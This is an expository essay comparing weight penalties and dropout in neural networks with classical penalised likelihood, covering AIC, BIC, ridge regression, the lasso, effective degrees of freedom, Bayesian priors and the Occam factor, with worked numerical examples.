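# L1, L2 and dropout regularisation in neural networks as complexity penalties, compared with classical penalised likelihood

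## What penalised likelihood is, and where neural networks differ

Regularisation keeps a statistical model from fitting its training data as closely as it could, in the hope that it will predict new data better. Statisticians have long done this by adding a penalty for complexity to the measure of misfit that they minimise. People who train neural networks do something that looks similar when they penalise large weights (the adjustable numbers in the network) or switch off parts of the network at random during training. The two practices can look identical when written as formulas. But a classical penalty usually applies to something a statistician would call complexity, such as the number of parameters or the wiggliness of a curve, and it is not obvious that the size of a network's weights measures anything about the function that the network computes.

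### Likelihood, overfitting and the charge

The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability that a statistical model with that value gives to the observed data. Suppose ten tosses of a coin produce seven heads, and write θ for the coin's probability of landing heads. The likelihood of θ is θ⁷(1−θ)³. Statisticians mostly work with minus the natural logarithm of the likelihood, called the negative log-likelihood, because the logarithm turns a product over examples into a sum. Smaller values mean a better fit. For the coin, the negative log-likelihood is 6.93 at θ = 0.5 and reaches its minimum of 6.11 at θ = 0.7.

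Familiar measures of misfit are special cases of the negative log-likelihood. For numerical outcomes with Gaussian noise of variance σ², it is the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ², plus a constant. For class labels, it is what machine-learning researchers call cross-entropy.

Minimising the negative log-likelihood works well for choosing parameters within a single model, but not for choosing between models of different sizes. Schwarz (1978) pointed out in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model* that it always favours the largest. For example, the best parabola can never fit worse than the best straight line, because a line is a parabola with no bend. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points will pass through every point, fitting the noise as well. This is overfitting, in which the fit to the training data keeps improving while predictions for new data get worse.

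Penalised likelihood deals with the problem by changing what the statistician minimises:

negative log-likelihood + charge for complexity

In the coin example, estimating θ instead of fixing it at 0.5 improves the fit by 0.82. Whether that justifies one extra parameter depends on the penalty per parameter, which classical statistics sets in two quite different ways.

### Charging for the number of parameters

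The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds k to the negative log-likelihood, where k is the number of freely fitted parameters. Schwarz's Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead adds (k/2) ln n, where n is the number of observations. Textbooks often double both criteria, so that AIC becomes 2k minus twice the log-likelihood, but this does not change how models rank.

Both penalties have a statistical derivation. Akaike wanted to estimate how much information a fitted model loses when it stands in for the process that generated the data. The log-likelihood on the training data is too optimistic, because the same data were used to choose the parameters and to score them. In large samples the excess averages about one unit per parameter, so the penalty is k. Schwarz asked which of several candidate models is most probable given the data, and found that for large n the answer depends on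 the maximised log-likelihood minus (k/2) ln n, plus a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. The (k/2) ln n term comes from averaging the likelihood over a prior on the parameters, but the formula does not depend on the details of that prior.

When two models are fitted to 100 observations and one has three more parameters than the other, AIC penalises the extra parameters by 3 and BIC by (3/2) ln 100, or 6.9. If the larger model improves the log-likelihood by 5, AIC favours it by 2, while BIC favours the smaller model by 1.9. BIC's penalty grows with the number of observations. With 28 observations and the same gain of 5, BIC would just favour the larger model too, while with 10,000 the penalty would be 13.8. BIC is stricter than AIC from 8 observations upwards, because its penalty per parameter, half of ln n, then exceeds AIC's penalty of 1.

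Schwarz went further and concluded that AIC cannot be optimal in large samples. This follows from his assumptions, which include a fixed loss for choosing the wrong model and a positive prior probability that each candidate is the true one. A forecaster who thinks every candidate is false and only wants the one that predicts best has little reason to accept those assumptions.

These criteria do not affect how the models are fitted. Each model is fitted by ordinary maximum likelihood, and the penalty is added only afterwards, when the models are compared.

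### Charging for size or roughness

The other classical approach keeps a large model and charges for how it uses its parameters. The charge then enters the fitting itself.

Ridge regression is the standard example of penalised likelihood. Hoerl and Kennard (1970) proposed it in *Ridge Regression* for linear regressions with strongly correlated predictors, where least-squares estimates are often badly off. The method adds small positive quantities to the diagonal of the matrix of cross-products that least squares inverts. This amounts to minimising the sum of squared errors plus a constant times the sum of squared coefficients. Tibshirani (1996) introduced the lasso in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*. It uses the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients instead and, unlike ridge regression, tends to set some coefficients to exactly zero.

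Tibshirani offered the lasso as a compromise between ridge regression and subset selection, which keeps some predictors and drops the rest. All three belong to a family of penalties on the sum of |β|^q over the coefficients β. Ridge regression has q = 2 and the lasso has q = 1. Subset selection is the limit as q falls to zero, where the sum becomes a count of the non-zero coefficients, the quantity that AIC and BIC penalise. The two classical approaches therefore meet only in this limit, at least in linear regression.

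Roughness penalties drop the coefficients altogether and charge the fitted function. They can rescue even a problem in which maximum likelihood has no answer at all. Suppose a statistician wants to estimate a probability density from a sample without assuming a bell curve or any other fixed form. Nothing then stops the estimate from piling its probability into ever taller spikes at the observed points, and the likelihood rises without limit. De Montricher, Tapia and Thompson (1974), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Probability Densities by Penalty Function Methods*, accordingly called the unpenalised procedure undefined, and took up a remedy that Good and Gaskins had suggested in 1971: subtract a roughness term from the log-likelihood. Mächler (1996), in *Density Estimation*, writes out Good and Gaskins' first version, for a density f, as

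λ ∫ f′(t)² / f(t) dt

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is larger for steep stretches of the density than for flat ones, and very large for spikes. A given slope adds more to the penalty where the density is low.

The smoothing spline does the same for regression. Shalizi (2024), in *Splines*, defines it as the curve m that minimises the mean squared error plus λ ∫ m″(x)² dx, where m″ is the second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends. When λ is infinite, the curve cannot bend, so it is the ordinary least-squares line. As λ approaches zero, the curve approaches the one that passes through every point with the least bending.

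The choice of penalty determines which functions the statistician treats as perfectly simple, namely those for which the penalty is zero. For the smoothing spline, these are straight lines. Mächler describes a penalty due to Silverman, on the third derivative of the log-density, that is zero only for Gaussian distributions, so infinite smoothing gives the usual normal fit. Good and Gaskins' penalty has no such convenient set of functions, which Mächler counts as a drawback.

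The smoothing spline is also a useful precedent for neural networks. It has n coefficients for n data points, so a penalty on the number of parameters would reject it, but the spline's own penalty limits its flexibility. The spline that Shalizi fits to 22 years of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index has about 5.9 effective degrees of freedom, meaning that it behaves like a model with about six freely fitted parameters.

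The drawback of this flexibility is that no theorem gives the value of λ. In a linear model, its natural scale depends on the units of the predictors (a coefficient per metre is a thousand times a coefficient per millimetre), which is why Tibshirani standardises them first. A parameter count does not depend on units. For ridge regression, *Ridge Regression*, a methods guide from Columbia Public Health, explains that the ideal strength depends on the unknown coefficients, so analysts can only estimate it, and they have not agreed on the best way to do so. The usual method is cross-validation, in which the analyst sets aside part of the data, fits the model to the rest at several values of λ, and keeps the λ whose fit scores best on the part set aside.

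Tuned and derived penalties can be similar. *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom* (Zhou and Landsittel, 2026) bases one of its complexity measures on Stone's result that AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation agree in large samples. AIC's penalty of one unit of log-likelihood per parameter is therefore roughly what cross-validation would give with enough data and a well-behaved model, but neural networks often meet neither condition.

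### What a neural network is

A feed-forward neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each unit in a layer takes the outputs of the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The commonest choice of function today is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not: max(0, z). With p inputs, one hidden layer of H units and a single output, the whole network is

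f(x) = v₀ + Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ₀ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ)

where the w's are the weights and biases going into the hidden units and the v's those going out. With a single input this is a chain of straight segments, and each hidden unit contributes at most one kink. Deep networks stack many such layers.

Ridge regression has a formula for its solution, but a neural network does not, so engineers find its weights by stochastic gradient descent. Starting from random weights, they draw a small random batch of training examples and move the weights a short distance in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch fastest. They repeat this step many thousands of times, and the learning rate sets its size. Because the loss has many local minima, the final weights depend on the random start, the order of the batches and when training stops. Classical theory describes the minimum of a penalised objective, which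 training may not reach.

### The penalties on networks, and one objective

Four devices recur in everything that follows.

- An L2 penalty adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss.
- An L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.
- Weight decay multiplies every weight by a factor slightly below one at each training step, which matches an L2 penalty under plain gradient descent but not under optimisers that adapt the step size weight by weight.
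- Dropout sets each input or hidden unit to zero with probability δ, the drop rate, at each training step and multiplies the survivors by 1/(1−δ), so that the average signal stays the same.

Weight decay was in use before there was much theory to explain it. In *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, Krogh and Hertz (1991) set out to explain why it had helped in simulations. They proved that, in a linear network, weight decay picks the smallest weight vector that solves the problem, which removes components of the weights that the training data do not constrain. They also proved that, at the right strength, it suppresses some of the effect of noise in the training targets. They then extended the argument to networks with hidden layers.

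Written out in full, with w for all the weights, the objective is one of

- NLL(w) + (λ/2) Σ w²
- NLL(w) + λ Σ |w|

where NLL(w) is the negative log-likelihood summed over all training examples. The factor of one half is there because the derivative of (λ/2)w² is simply λw. Authors differ on these conventions and the differences are easy to trip over. Deep-learning software usually averages the loss over examples, and a strength of λ′ next to an averaged loss corresponds to λ = nλ′ next to a summed one. The sum also makes the comparison with AIC and BIC direct, since their charges are in the same units: a penalty of 3 offsets a log-likelihood gain of 3, whatever it is a penalty on.

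### Why counting parameters fails

A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units that sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes is small by current standards. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the network has 785,000 weights and biases in its hidden layer and 10,010 in its output layer, 795,010 in total. MNIST, the standard data set for this task, has 60,000 training images.

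AIC adds a penalty of 795,010 to this network's negative log-likelihood. A model with no parameters, which ignores the image and gives each digit a probability of one tenth, has no penalty and a negative log-likelihood on the training set of 60,000 × ln 10, or about 138,000. Lower scores are better, but even if the network predicted every training label with certainty, its score would be nearly six times as high as that of the model with no parameters. BIC's penalty for the network is about 4.4 million. Yet networks of this kind, trained in the ordinary way, classify around 98% of new digits correctly.

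The criteria go wrong here because neural networks break the assumptions behind them. Both derivations assume that the number of observations grows while the number of parameters stays fixed, and that each parameter has its own distinct effect on the predictions. Even a small network violates the second assumption, because swapping two hidden units along with their weights changes the parameters but not the function.

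Zhou and Landsittel measured the mismatch on networks small enough to refit many times. They generated 200 yes-or-no outcomes at random, independently of the inputs, and trained networks with one hidden layer and an L2 penalty. Then they flipped a tenth of the outcomes at a time, refitted, and recorded how far the fitted probabilities moved. The more these probabilities move, the more effective degrees of freedom the model has. The table gives results for their smallest and largest networks with three kinds of input, with λ converted to the convention above (their penalty omits the factor of one half).

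| Inputs | Parameters | Effective degrees of freedom, λ = 0.02 | Effective degrees of freedom, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 binary | 9 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 binary | 41 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 continuous | 9 | 10.2 | 5.0 |
| 2 continuous | 41 | 39.1 | 6.6 |
| 8 continuous | 21 | 36.1 | 26.8 |
| 8 continuous | 101 | 178.4 | 116.4 |

Two binary inputs have only four combinations, so the network's predictions come down to four numbers however many weights it has, which explains the first two rows. With two continuous inputs, the 41-parameter network uses nearly all its parameters when the penalty is weak, but behaves like a model with fewer than seven when the penalty is ten times stronger. In the last rows, the network with 101 parameters behaves as if it had 178. A likely reason is that training can adjust the position of each hidden unit's bend as well as its size, which gives the unit more ways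 to fit noise than a single regression coefficient has. The parameter count can therefore overstate or understate a network's effective complexity, depending on the inputs and on λ. These are tiny networks with smooth logistic units instead of ReLUs, trained on pure noise, and the numbers will not carry over to large networks.

There is evidence that judging larger networks by their parameter count can lead to the wrong conclusion about which will do better on new data. In the experiments of *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), performance on new data could keep improving as networks gained parameters, most clearly in ResNets, a widely used design for image recognition. The paper's own complexity measure, Riemannian Dimension, fell as the networks grew wider or deeper. It was also about a thousand times smaller than the VC dimension, a classical measure based on how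 many points a class of models can label in every possible way. The trend is a correlation across trained networks, and is decent evidence against the raw parameter count but weaker evidence for Riemannian Dimension as its replacement. Large networks can also fit randomly assigned labels, so spare capacity alone cannot explain why they generalise on real ones.

### Two meanings of "implicit"

If the parameter count is no use as a measure of complexity, one might hope that weight penalties and dropout control complexity instead, as the roughness penalty does for the spline. L1 and L2 penalties, weight decay and dropout are all forms of explicit regularisation, meaning a term or source of noise that someone adds on purpose. Researchers distinguish this from implicit regularisation, a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the architecture or the optimiser with nothing added.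 An example is the tendency of stochastic gradient descent to end up in some regions of low loss rather than others.

People also say that weight penalties control complexity "implicitly" in a different sense, meaning that the penalty is added on purpose but does not measure the function's complexity directly. "Indirectly" is a better word for this. Shalizi's spline penalty depends on the curve's second derivative, so identical curves always get the same penalty, whereas an L2 penalty depends only on the weights, so identical functions can get different penalties. For example, a single ReLU unit with one input, no bias, an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 6 outputs 6x for positive x and zero for negative x. An incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 give the same function, but the squared weights sum to 13 instead of 37.

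In linear regression, penalising the coefficients differs little from penalising the steepness of the function, because each coefficient is the function's slope in one direction. Dropout is further from classical penalised likelihood than L1 and L2 are, because it adds noise during training and no term to the objective.

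## How L2 and L1 penalties shrink a linear model

The effects of L2 and L1 penalties can be derived exactly in linear regression, unlike in a neural network. The model predicts a numerical outcome as a weighted sum of p predictors with coefficients β. For simplicity, the formulas below assume that the noise has variance 1 and that every variable has mean zero, so the model needs no intercept. The negative log-likelihood is then half the sum of squared errors, plus a constant. For any other noise variance σ², λσ² replaces λ in the shrinkage formulas.

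### The L2 penalty, one direction at a time

Write X for the table of predictors, with one row per observation, and y for the outcomes. The L2-penalised fit minimises

½ Σ (errors)² + (λ/2) Σ β²

and setting the derivative to zero gives

(XᵀX + λI) β = Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. Least squares solves the same equation without λI. If two predictors nearly duplicate each other, some combination of them hardly varies in the data, and least squares has to divide by a number close to zero to estimate its coefficient. Adding λ to the diagonal raises all these divisors by λ and, as Hastie (2020) puts it in *Ridge Regularization*, takes the problem away.

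The singular value decomposition, a standard piece of matrix algebra, rewrites the predictors as uncorrelated combinations of the originals, also known as principal components. Each combination has a squared singular value d², which is its sum of squares over all the observations. It is large in directions where the data vary a lot. If least squares gives a coefficient a in some direction, the L2 penalty turns it into

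a × d² / (d² + λ)

Suppose a data set has three directions with d² = 100, 10 and 1, and λ = 10. The shrinkage factors are then 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09. The penalty barely changes the coefficient in the first direction, which the data determine well, and nearly removes the coefficient in the third, which they determine poorly.

Hastie gives another way to get the same estimates, which explains the formula. Add p made-up observations to the data, each with an outcome of zero, a value of √λ on one predictor and zero on the rest, and then run ordinary least squares. The made-up data contribute a sum of squares of λ in every direction, so d²/(d²+λ) is simply the real data's share of the total. (Adding random noise to the real inputs has nearly the same effect.)

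Shrinkage makes the estimates wrong on average, but it also makes them vary less from sample to sample. If the true coefficient in some direction is α, the expected squared error is 1/d² for least squares and

(λα / (d²+λ))² + d² / (d²+λ)²

for the penalised estimate, where the first term is the squared bias and the second the variance. A little algebra shows that the penalised estimate is better whenever α² is below 2/λ + 1/d². With λ = 10, this means a true coefficient between −1.10 and 1.10 where d² = 1, but between −0.46 and 0.46 where d² = 100. Hastie's simulation, with 100 observations and 54 predictors, shows how much this can matter. The least-squares coefficients were unbiased but wild, and the penalised ones were much closer to the truth.

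### Effective degrees of freedom

The shrunken model still has three coefficients, but two of them have lost half or more of their freedom to follow the data, so the count overstates the model's flexibility. *On the "degrees of freedom" of the lasso* (Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2007) uses a definition of degrees of freedom that covers any fitting method. It sums the covariance between each outcome and its fitted value over the observations, then divides by the noise variance. The result measures how closely the fit follows the noise. Least squares with k predictors chosen in advance has exactly k degrees of freedom.

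For the L2 penalty, the effective degrees of freedom are the sum of the shrinkage factors, Σ d²/(d²+λ). In the example, this is 0.91 + 0.50 + 0.09 = 1.5, so the three-parameter model has 1.5 effective degrees of freedom. Neural networks have no such formula, but Zhou and Landsittel estimate a similar quantity for them in an experiment with flipped outcomes.

The effective number of parameters depends on the definition. *A semi-automatic method to guide the choice of ridge parameter* (2012) lists two others, both of which also give p for least squares. One sums the squares of the shrinkage factors and gives 1.08 here. The other, which statisticians use when estimating the noise variance, gives 1.92. AIC uses the sum of the unsquared factors.

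### The L1 penalty and soft thresholding

The L1 penalty has no general formula, but there is one for orthonormal predictors, meaning predictors that are uncorrelated and scaled so that d² = 1 in every direction. Tibshirani gives the solution in that case. The penalty moves each least-squares estimate towards zero by a fixed amount, which is λ in the convention used here, and stops at zero:

sign(a) × max(|a| − λ, 0)

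Statisticians call the L1 penalty's effect soft thresholding. The L2 penalty instead multiplies every estimate by 1/(1+λ). Subset selection with AIC adds a penalty of 1 for each predictor it keeps. Dropping a predictor with estimate a raises the negative log-likelihood by a²/2, so AIC drops it if |a| is below √2 and otherwise leaves its estimate unchanged.

| Least-squares estimate | L2, λ = 1 | L1, λ = 1 | Subset selection by AIC |
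|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The L1 penalty selects predictors, as a penalty on the number of parameters does, but it also shrinks the coefficients of those it keeps. In Tibshirani's regression of a prostate cancer marker on eight clinical measurements, the lasso and subset selection kept the same three predictors. But the coefficient on tumour volume was 0.69 under least squares, 0.65 under subset selection and 0.56 under the lasso.

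The L1 penalty produces exact zeros because the absolute-value function has a corner at zero. Moving a coefficient slightly away from zero improves the fit at a rate equal to the size of its least-squares estimate, which is 0.5 per unit for the second row of the table. The L1 penalty immediately rises by λ = 1 per unit, which outweighs the improvement, so the coefficient stays at zero. The L2 penalty rises by λβ per unit, which is zero at β = 0, so even a tiny improvement in fit moves the coefficient. The same rule holds with correlated predictors, except that the rate of improvement depends on what the other predictors have left unexplained.

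Tibshirani makes the same argument with a picture. For two coefficients, the points with a given L1 penalty form a square standing on one corner, and the points with a given L2 penalty form a circle. The curves of equal misfit are ellipses around the least-squares estimate, and the solution is the first point at which a growing ellipse touches the shape. The ellipse often touches the square at a corner, where one coefficient is zero, but it rarely touches the circle where a coefficient is zero, because the circle has no corners.

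The two penalties also treat duplicated predictors differently. If the coefficients of two identical predictors must sum to 2, their squares sum to 2 when both are 1 and to 4 when one is 2 and the other is 0, so the L2 penalty splits the total evenly. The absolute values sum to 2 in both cases, so the L1 penalty does not favour either solution.

### Counting the lasso's parameters

Zou and colleagues proved that the lasso's degrees of freedom equal the expected number of non-zero coefficients, so the number in a single fit is an unbiased estimate of the degrees of freedom. Their proof requires linearly independent predictors. *The degrees of freedom of the Lasso for general design matrix* (2011) extends the result to any set of predictors, even when there are more predictors than observations.

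This theorem is surprising because the lasso searches for its predictors, and searching usually adds degrees of freedom beyond the number of fitted parameters. Zou and colleagues give the example of picking the predictor that correlates best with the outcome and fitting a regression on it alone. The model has one parameter but more than one degree of freedom, because the search also gave it a chance to fit noise.

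Suppose 100 orthonormal predictors are unrelated to the outcome and the noise variance is 1. Each least-squares estimate is then pure noise and exceeds √2 in absolute value about 16% of the time. Subset selection by AIC therefore keeps about 16 predictors on average, and AIC's penalty counts only those 16 parameters. But selection keeps the estimates that noise has made large, so the procedure has about 57 degrees of freedom by the covariance definition. The lasso with λ = √2 keeps the same predictors but shrinks each estimate towards zero by √2, which exactly offsets the degrees of freedom added by the search and leaves about 16.

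AIC's penalty of one log-likelihood unit per parameter is right for a model chosen in advance but too low for the best model found in a large search. The number of nonzero coefficients measures complexity more accurately for the lasso than for such a search, although the lasso's shrinkage also biases truly large coefficients toward zero.

### Putting a penalty on AIC's scale

With degrees of freedom, an analyst can use classical criteria to compare penalised fits. Zou and colleagues define AIC and BIC for the lasso by replacing the parameter count with the degrees of freedom. The analyst then picks the λ that minimises the chosen criterion. In their diabetes example with ten original predictors, both criteria gave a lasso fit with seven non-zero coefficients. With 64 predictors, after adding squares and interactions, the version equivalent to AIC gave 15 non-zero coefficients and BIC gave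 11.

This charge is different from the penalty in the fitting objective. If the least-squares coefficient is 0.5 in each of the three directions with d² = 100, 10 and 1, raising λ from 0 to 10 increases the negative log-likelihood by 0.52 and cuts the degrees of freedom from 3 to 1.5, so AIC improves by 0.98. If the coefficients are all 1 instead, the negative log-likelihood rises by 2.08 for the same saving of 1.5, so AIC is better with no penalty. At λ = 10, the term (λ/2) Σβ² in the objective is 1.36 in the first case and 5.42 in the second, but the degrees of freedom are 1.5 in both.

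Unlike AIC's k, the L2 term helps determine the fitted coefficients at a given λ, and its value depends on their size. The classical measure of complexity is the degrees of freedom, which under an L2 penalty depend only on λ and the predictors. The value of the L2 term is therefore not a correct measure of the model's complexity, even in linear regression.

### The penalties as priors

Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the coefficients that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, up to a constant. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

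−log posterior = negative log-likelihood − log prior + constant

This has the form of a penalised likelihood. The coefficients that minimise it have the highest posterior density and are called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

For an L2 penalty, the matching prior is a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, independently for each coefficient. With variance τ², minus its logarithm is β²/(2τ²) plus a constant, so

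λ = 1/τ²

For an L1 penalty it is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its density is (1/2b) exp(−|β|/b), where b sets the width, so

λ = 1/b

An L2 penalty with λ = 10 thus corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 0.32, and an L1 penalty with λ = 1 to a Laplace prior with b = 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. These formulas hold when the penalty is added to the negative log-likelihood. Hastie adds it to the plain sum of squared errors, which makes the L2 formula λ = σ²/τ². Tibshirani also uses the plain sum of squares but writes b = 1/λ, which is exact only if the noise variance is one half.

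The Gaussian prior also explains the shrinkage factor. In each direction, the estimate is a weighted average of the least-squares coefficient and zero, with weights d², the information from the data, and λ, the information from the prior. The penalty λ can differ between directions, and *Bayesian Global-Local Regularization* (2025) treats a version that gives each direction its own penalty.

If the penalties are priors, each should do well when the true coefficients look like draws from its prior. Tibshirani's simulations with eight predictors are consistent with this. When all eight true coefficients were 0.85, the median squared error was 2.30 for ridge regression, 5.30 for the lasso with λ chosen by cross-validation, and 6.50 for least squares. An L2 penalty is a poor choice when a few predictors have large effects and the rest have none. When one coefficient was 5 and the others were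 zero, the error was 0.89 for the lasso, 2.89 for least squares, and 3.53 for ridge regression.

### The lasso's posterior is not sparse

A Bayesian interpretation suits the L2 penalty well because the posterior is Gaussian, so its mode is also its mean. It suits the L1 penalty less well. The Laplace prior is continuous, so the prior and the posterior both give zero probability to a coefficient being exactly zero, and exact zeros appear only at the posterior mode.

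For the least-squares estimate of 0.5 in the table, with λ = 1, the posterior peaks at exactly zero, which is the lasso estimate, but a coefficient drawn from it would never be exactly zero. The posterior mean is 0.24, the standard deviation is 0.70, and the probability that the coefficient is positive is 63%.

In small problems the difference may not matter much. In *The Bayesian Lasso*, Park and Casella (2008) computed the full posterior for the diabetes data, which has 442 observations and ten predictors. The posterior medians were close to the lasso estimates, though none were exactly zero, and every lasso estimate lay inside the corresponding 95% interval.

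With many coefficients, the posterior can be badly wrong even when its peak is right. Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2015), in *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors*, study n coefficients, each observed once with noise of variance 1. For sparse problems like this, the usual lasso choice is a λ of about √(2 ln n), which estimates the coefficients almost as well as any method can. They prove that if the true coefficients are all zero, the posterior with this λ puts almost none of its probability near the truth. For n = 10,000, λ is 4.3, and the lasso will usually correctly estimate every coefficient as zero, while a typical draw from the posterior is more than 30 units away from the truth.

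They explain that the same λ must be large enough to push 10,000 useless coefficients to zero and moderate enough for a Laplace prior to describe the useful ones. They conclude that the lasso performs well because of the geometry of the corner, not because of its Bayesian connection. This seems right, and it weakens any argument that uses "L1 is a Laplace prior" to infer what the analyst believes.

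The prior that Castillo and colleagues recommend first draws the number of non-zero coefficients, s, then which coefficients they are, and then their values. One version gives s a probability proportional to c⁻ˢp⁻ᵃˢ, where p is the number of predictors and a and c are positive constants. Minus the logarithm of this is s × (a ln p + ln c), a fixed penalty per non-zero coefficient. They needed this penalty on the parameter count to make the posterior sparse as a whole. With 1,000 predictors, a = 1 and c = 1, the penalty is 6.9 per non-zero coefficient, excluding the further penalty for choosing which coefficients are non-zero.

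### What happens as the data accumulate

Each new observation adds to the sums of squares, so d² grows roughly in proportion to n. If λ is fixed, the penalty therefore shrinks the coefficients less as data accumulate, just as a fixed prior loses influence in Bayesian inference. Suppose λ = 10 and the three directions have d² = 100, 10 and 1 after 100 observations. After 10,000 observations, the d² values are about 10,000, 1,000 and 100, the shrinkage factors are 0.999, 0.99 and 0.91, and the degrees of freedom have risen from 1.5 to 2.9.

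Knight and Fu (2000) show in *Asymptotics for Lasso-Type Estimators* that, with a fixed number of predictors, both penalised estimates converge to the true coefficients if λ/n tends to zero as the sample size n grows. If λ/√n also tends to zero, they have the same large-sample distribution as least squares. A fixed λ meets both conditions.

With a fixed λ, the L1 penalty sets fewer coefficients to zero as the sample grows. For standardised, uncorrelated predictors the threshold is λ/n, while the noise in each estimate shrinks only as 1/√n. With λ = 1, the lasso drops about 8% of useless predictors at n = 100 and under 1% at n = 10,000. AIC and BIC penalise the number of parameters rather than their size. AIC drops 84% of useless predictors at any sample size, and BIC drops nearly all of them once n is large. For the lasso to drop a constant share, λ has to grow in proportion to √n. Knight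 and Fu show that the estimates of the nonzero coefficients then have a bias that stays comparable in size to their standard errors.

Deep-learning software averages the loss over the n training examples, so a fixed penalty strength λ′ is equivalent to λ = nλ′ on the summed loss, and the shrinkage factors stay the same as n grows. By Knight and Fu's first condition, the estimates then converge to shrunken values instead of the true ones. The corresponding prior has variance 1/(nλ′), so doubling the training set without changing λ′ halves the prior variance.

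## Why a prior on weights is only part of a classical complexity charge

An L2 penalty can be read as minus the logarithm of a Gaussian prior, and BIC also starts from a prior. Minimising the L2-penalised loss finds the peak of the posterior, whereas Schwarz derived BIC by averaging the likelihood over the prior. Most of BIC's complexity penalty comes from that averaging.

### Averaging over the prior

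The marginal likelihood of a model is the probability that the model gives to the data D before anyone has fitted its parameters w:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

For the coin that came up heads seven times in ten, a model that fixes θ at 0.5 has no parameter to average over, and its negative log-likelihood is 6.93. A second model leaves θ free, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Averaging θ⁷(1−θ)³ over that prior gives 1/1320, whose negative logarithm is 7.19, so the fair-coin model scores slightly better. The second model reaches 6.11 at its best θ, so the averaging has added a charge of 1.08 for one parameter, close to BIC's charge of ½ ln 10, or 1.15.

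The charge arises because a model's probabilities for all possible outcomes must add up to one. The model with θ free gives each of the eleven possible head counts the same probability, 0.091. The fair-coin model gives 0.246 to five heads, 0.117 to seven and only 0.001 to ten. The flexible model would win easily if the coin had landed heads ten times, but the probability it gives to such extreme results leaves less for ordinary ones.

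Few models allow an exact average, but the Laplace approximation often comes close. Write M(w) for the negative log-likelihood minus the log-prior, which is the penalised objective up to a constant, and ŵ for the MAP estimate that minimises it. Near ŵ, M looks like a bowl:

M(w) ≈ M(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ A (w − ŵ)

where A is the matrix of second derivatives of M at ŵ, or its curvature. The marginal likelihood is the integral of exp(−M). With the bowl in place of M this is a Gaussian integral, which equals exp(−M(ŵ)) × (2π)^(k/2) / √det A for k parameters. Taking minus the logarithm gives

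−ln p(D) ≈ NLL(ŵ) − ln p(ŵ) + ½ ln det A − (k/2) ln 2π

With a single parameter, 1/√A is the standard deviation s of the posterior, its width. If the prior is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the constants cancel and the charge on top of the misfit is

ŵ²/(2τ²) + ln(τ/s)

The first part of the classical complexity charge is the L2 penalty with λ = 1/τ², where τ is the prior standard deviation. The second part penalises how much the data have narrowed the range of plausible weights. Suppose the prior is N(0, 1), the optimal weight is 1 and the posterior width is 0.1. The L2 term is then 0.5 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) and the width term is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, so the L2 term is only 18% of the total.

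With 100 times as much data and the optimum still at 1, the width falls to 0.01. The width term doubles to 4.6 nats while the L2 term stays at 0.5. In general the curvature grows in proportion to the number of observations n, so A ≈ nJ, where J is the average curvature per observation, and

½ ln det A ≈ (k/2) ln n + ½ ln det J

The first term on the right is BIC's complexity penalty. BIC drops the other terms because they stay bounded as n grows. One of them is the log-prior, which an L2 penalty keeps.

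Deep-learning practice changes the calculation but does not bring the two closer. If an engineer averages the loss over the data and keeps the penalty strength λ′ fixed, the prior narrows as the dataset grows. In the example, the prior's standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.1 while the posterior's falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

| Data | λ on the summed loss | L2 term | Width term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
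| 100 times as much, λ fixed | 1 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| 100 times as much, λ′ fixed | 100 | 50 | 2.3 |

Now the L2 term grows in proportion to n, much faster than BIC's charge, and the width term does not grow at all.

In linear regression at a given λ, dropping the width term leaves the MAP estimate unchanged, because the curvature, d² + λ in each direction, does not depend on the coefficients. The curvature of a neural network's loss does depend on the weights. Suppose two solutions have the same misfit and the same sum of squared weights, but the posterior around one is ten times wider in each of 100 directions. The L2-penalised objective is the same for both, but the neighbourhood of the wider one contributes more to the marginal likelihood, by 100 × ln 10, or about 230 nats.

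### The Occam factor

MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992) splits the marginal likelihood, which it calls the "evidence", into the product of the likelihood at the best fit and an Occam factor, a number below one that penalises complexity. For one parameter with a uniform prior, the Occam factor is the posterior width divided by the prior width. If the prior allows a range of 20 and the data narrow it to 0.2, the factor is 1/100, and the complexity charge, its negative log, is 4.6 nats. MacKay interprets such a model as 100 submodels, of which the data rule out all but one.

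Unlike a parameter count, the Occam factor depends on what the extra parameters can do. MacKay fitted several kinds of curve to 37 noisy points, all with a penalty on the squared coefficients. With polynomials, the marginal likelihood rose steeply as the degree increased, peaked, and then sank slowly, because the charge for k superfluous terms grows only as k ln n while the penalty for misfit grows as n. With radial basis functions, which are bumps of a fixed width spaced evenly along the axis, the marginal likelihood did not decline even past about 50 bumps, because packing bumps of the same width more closely produces hardly any new curves. This was a one-dimensional problem with a linear model, but it shows that hundreds of extra parameters can add almost nothing to a Bayesian complexity charge.

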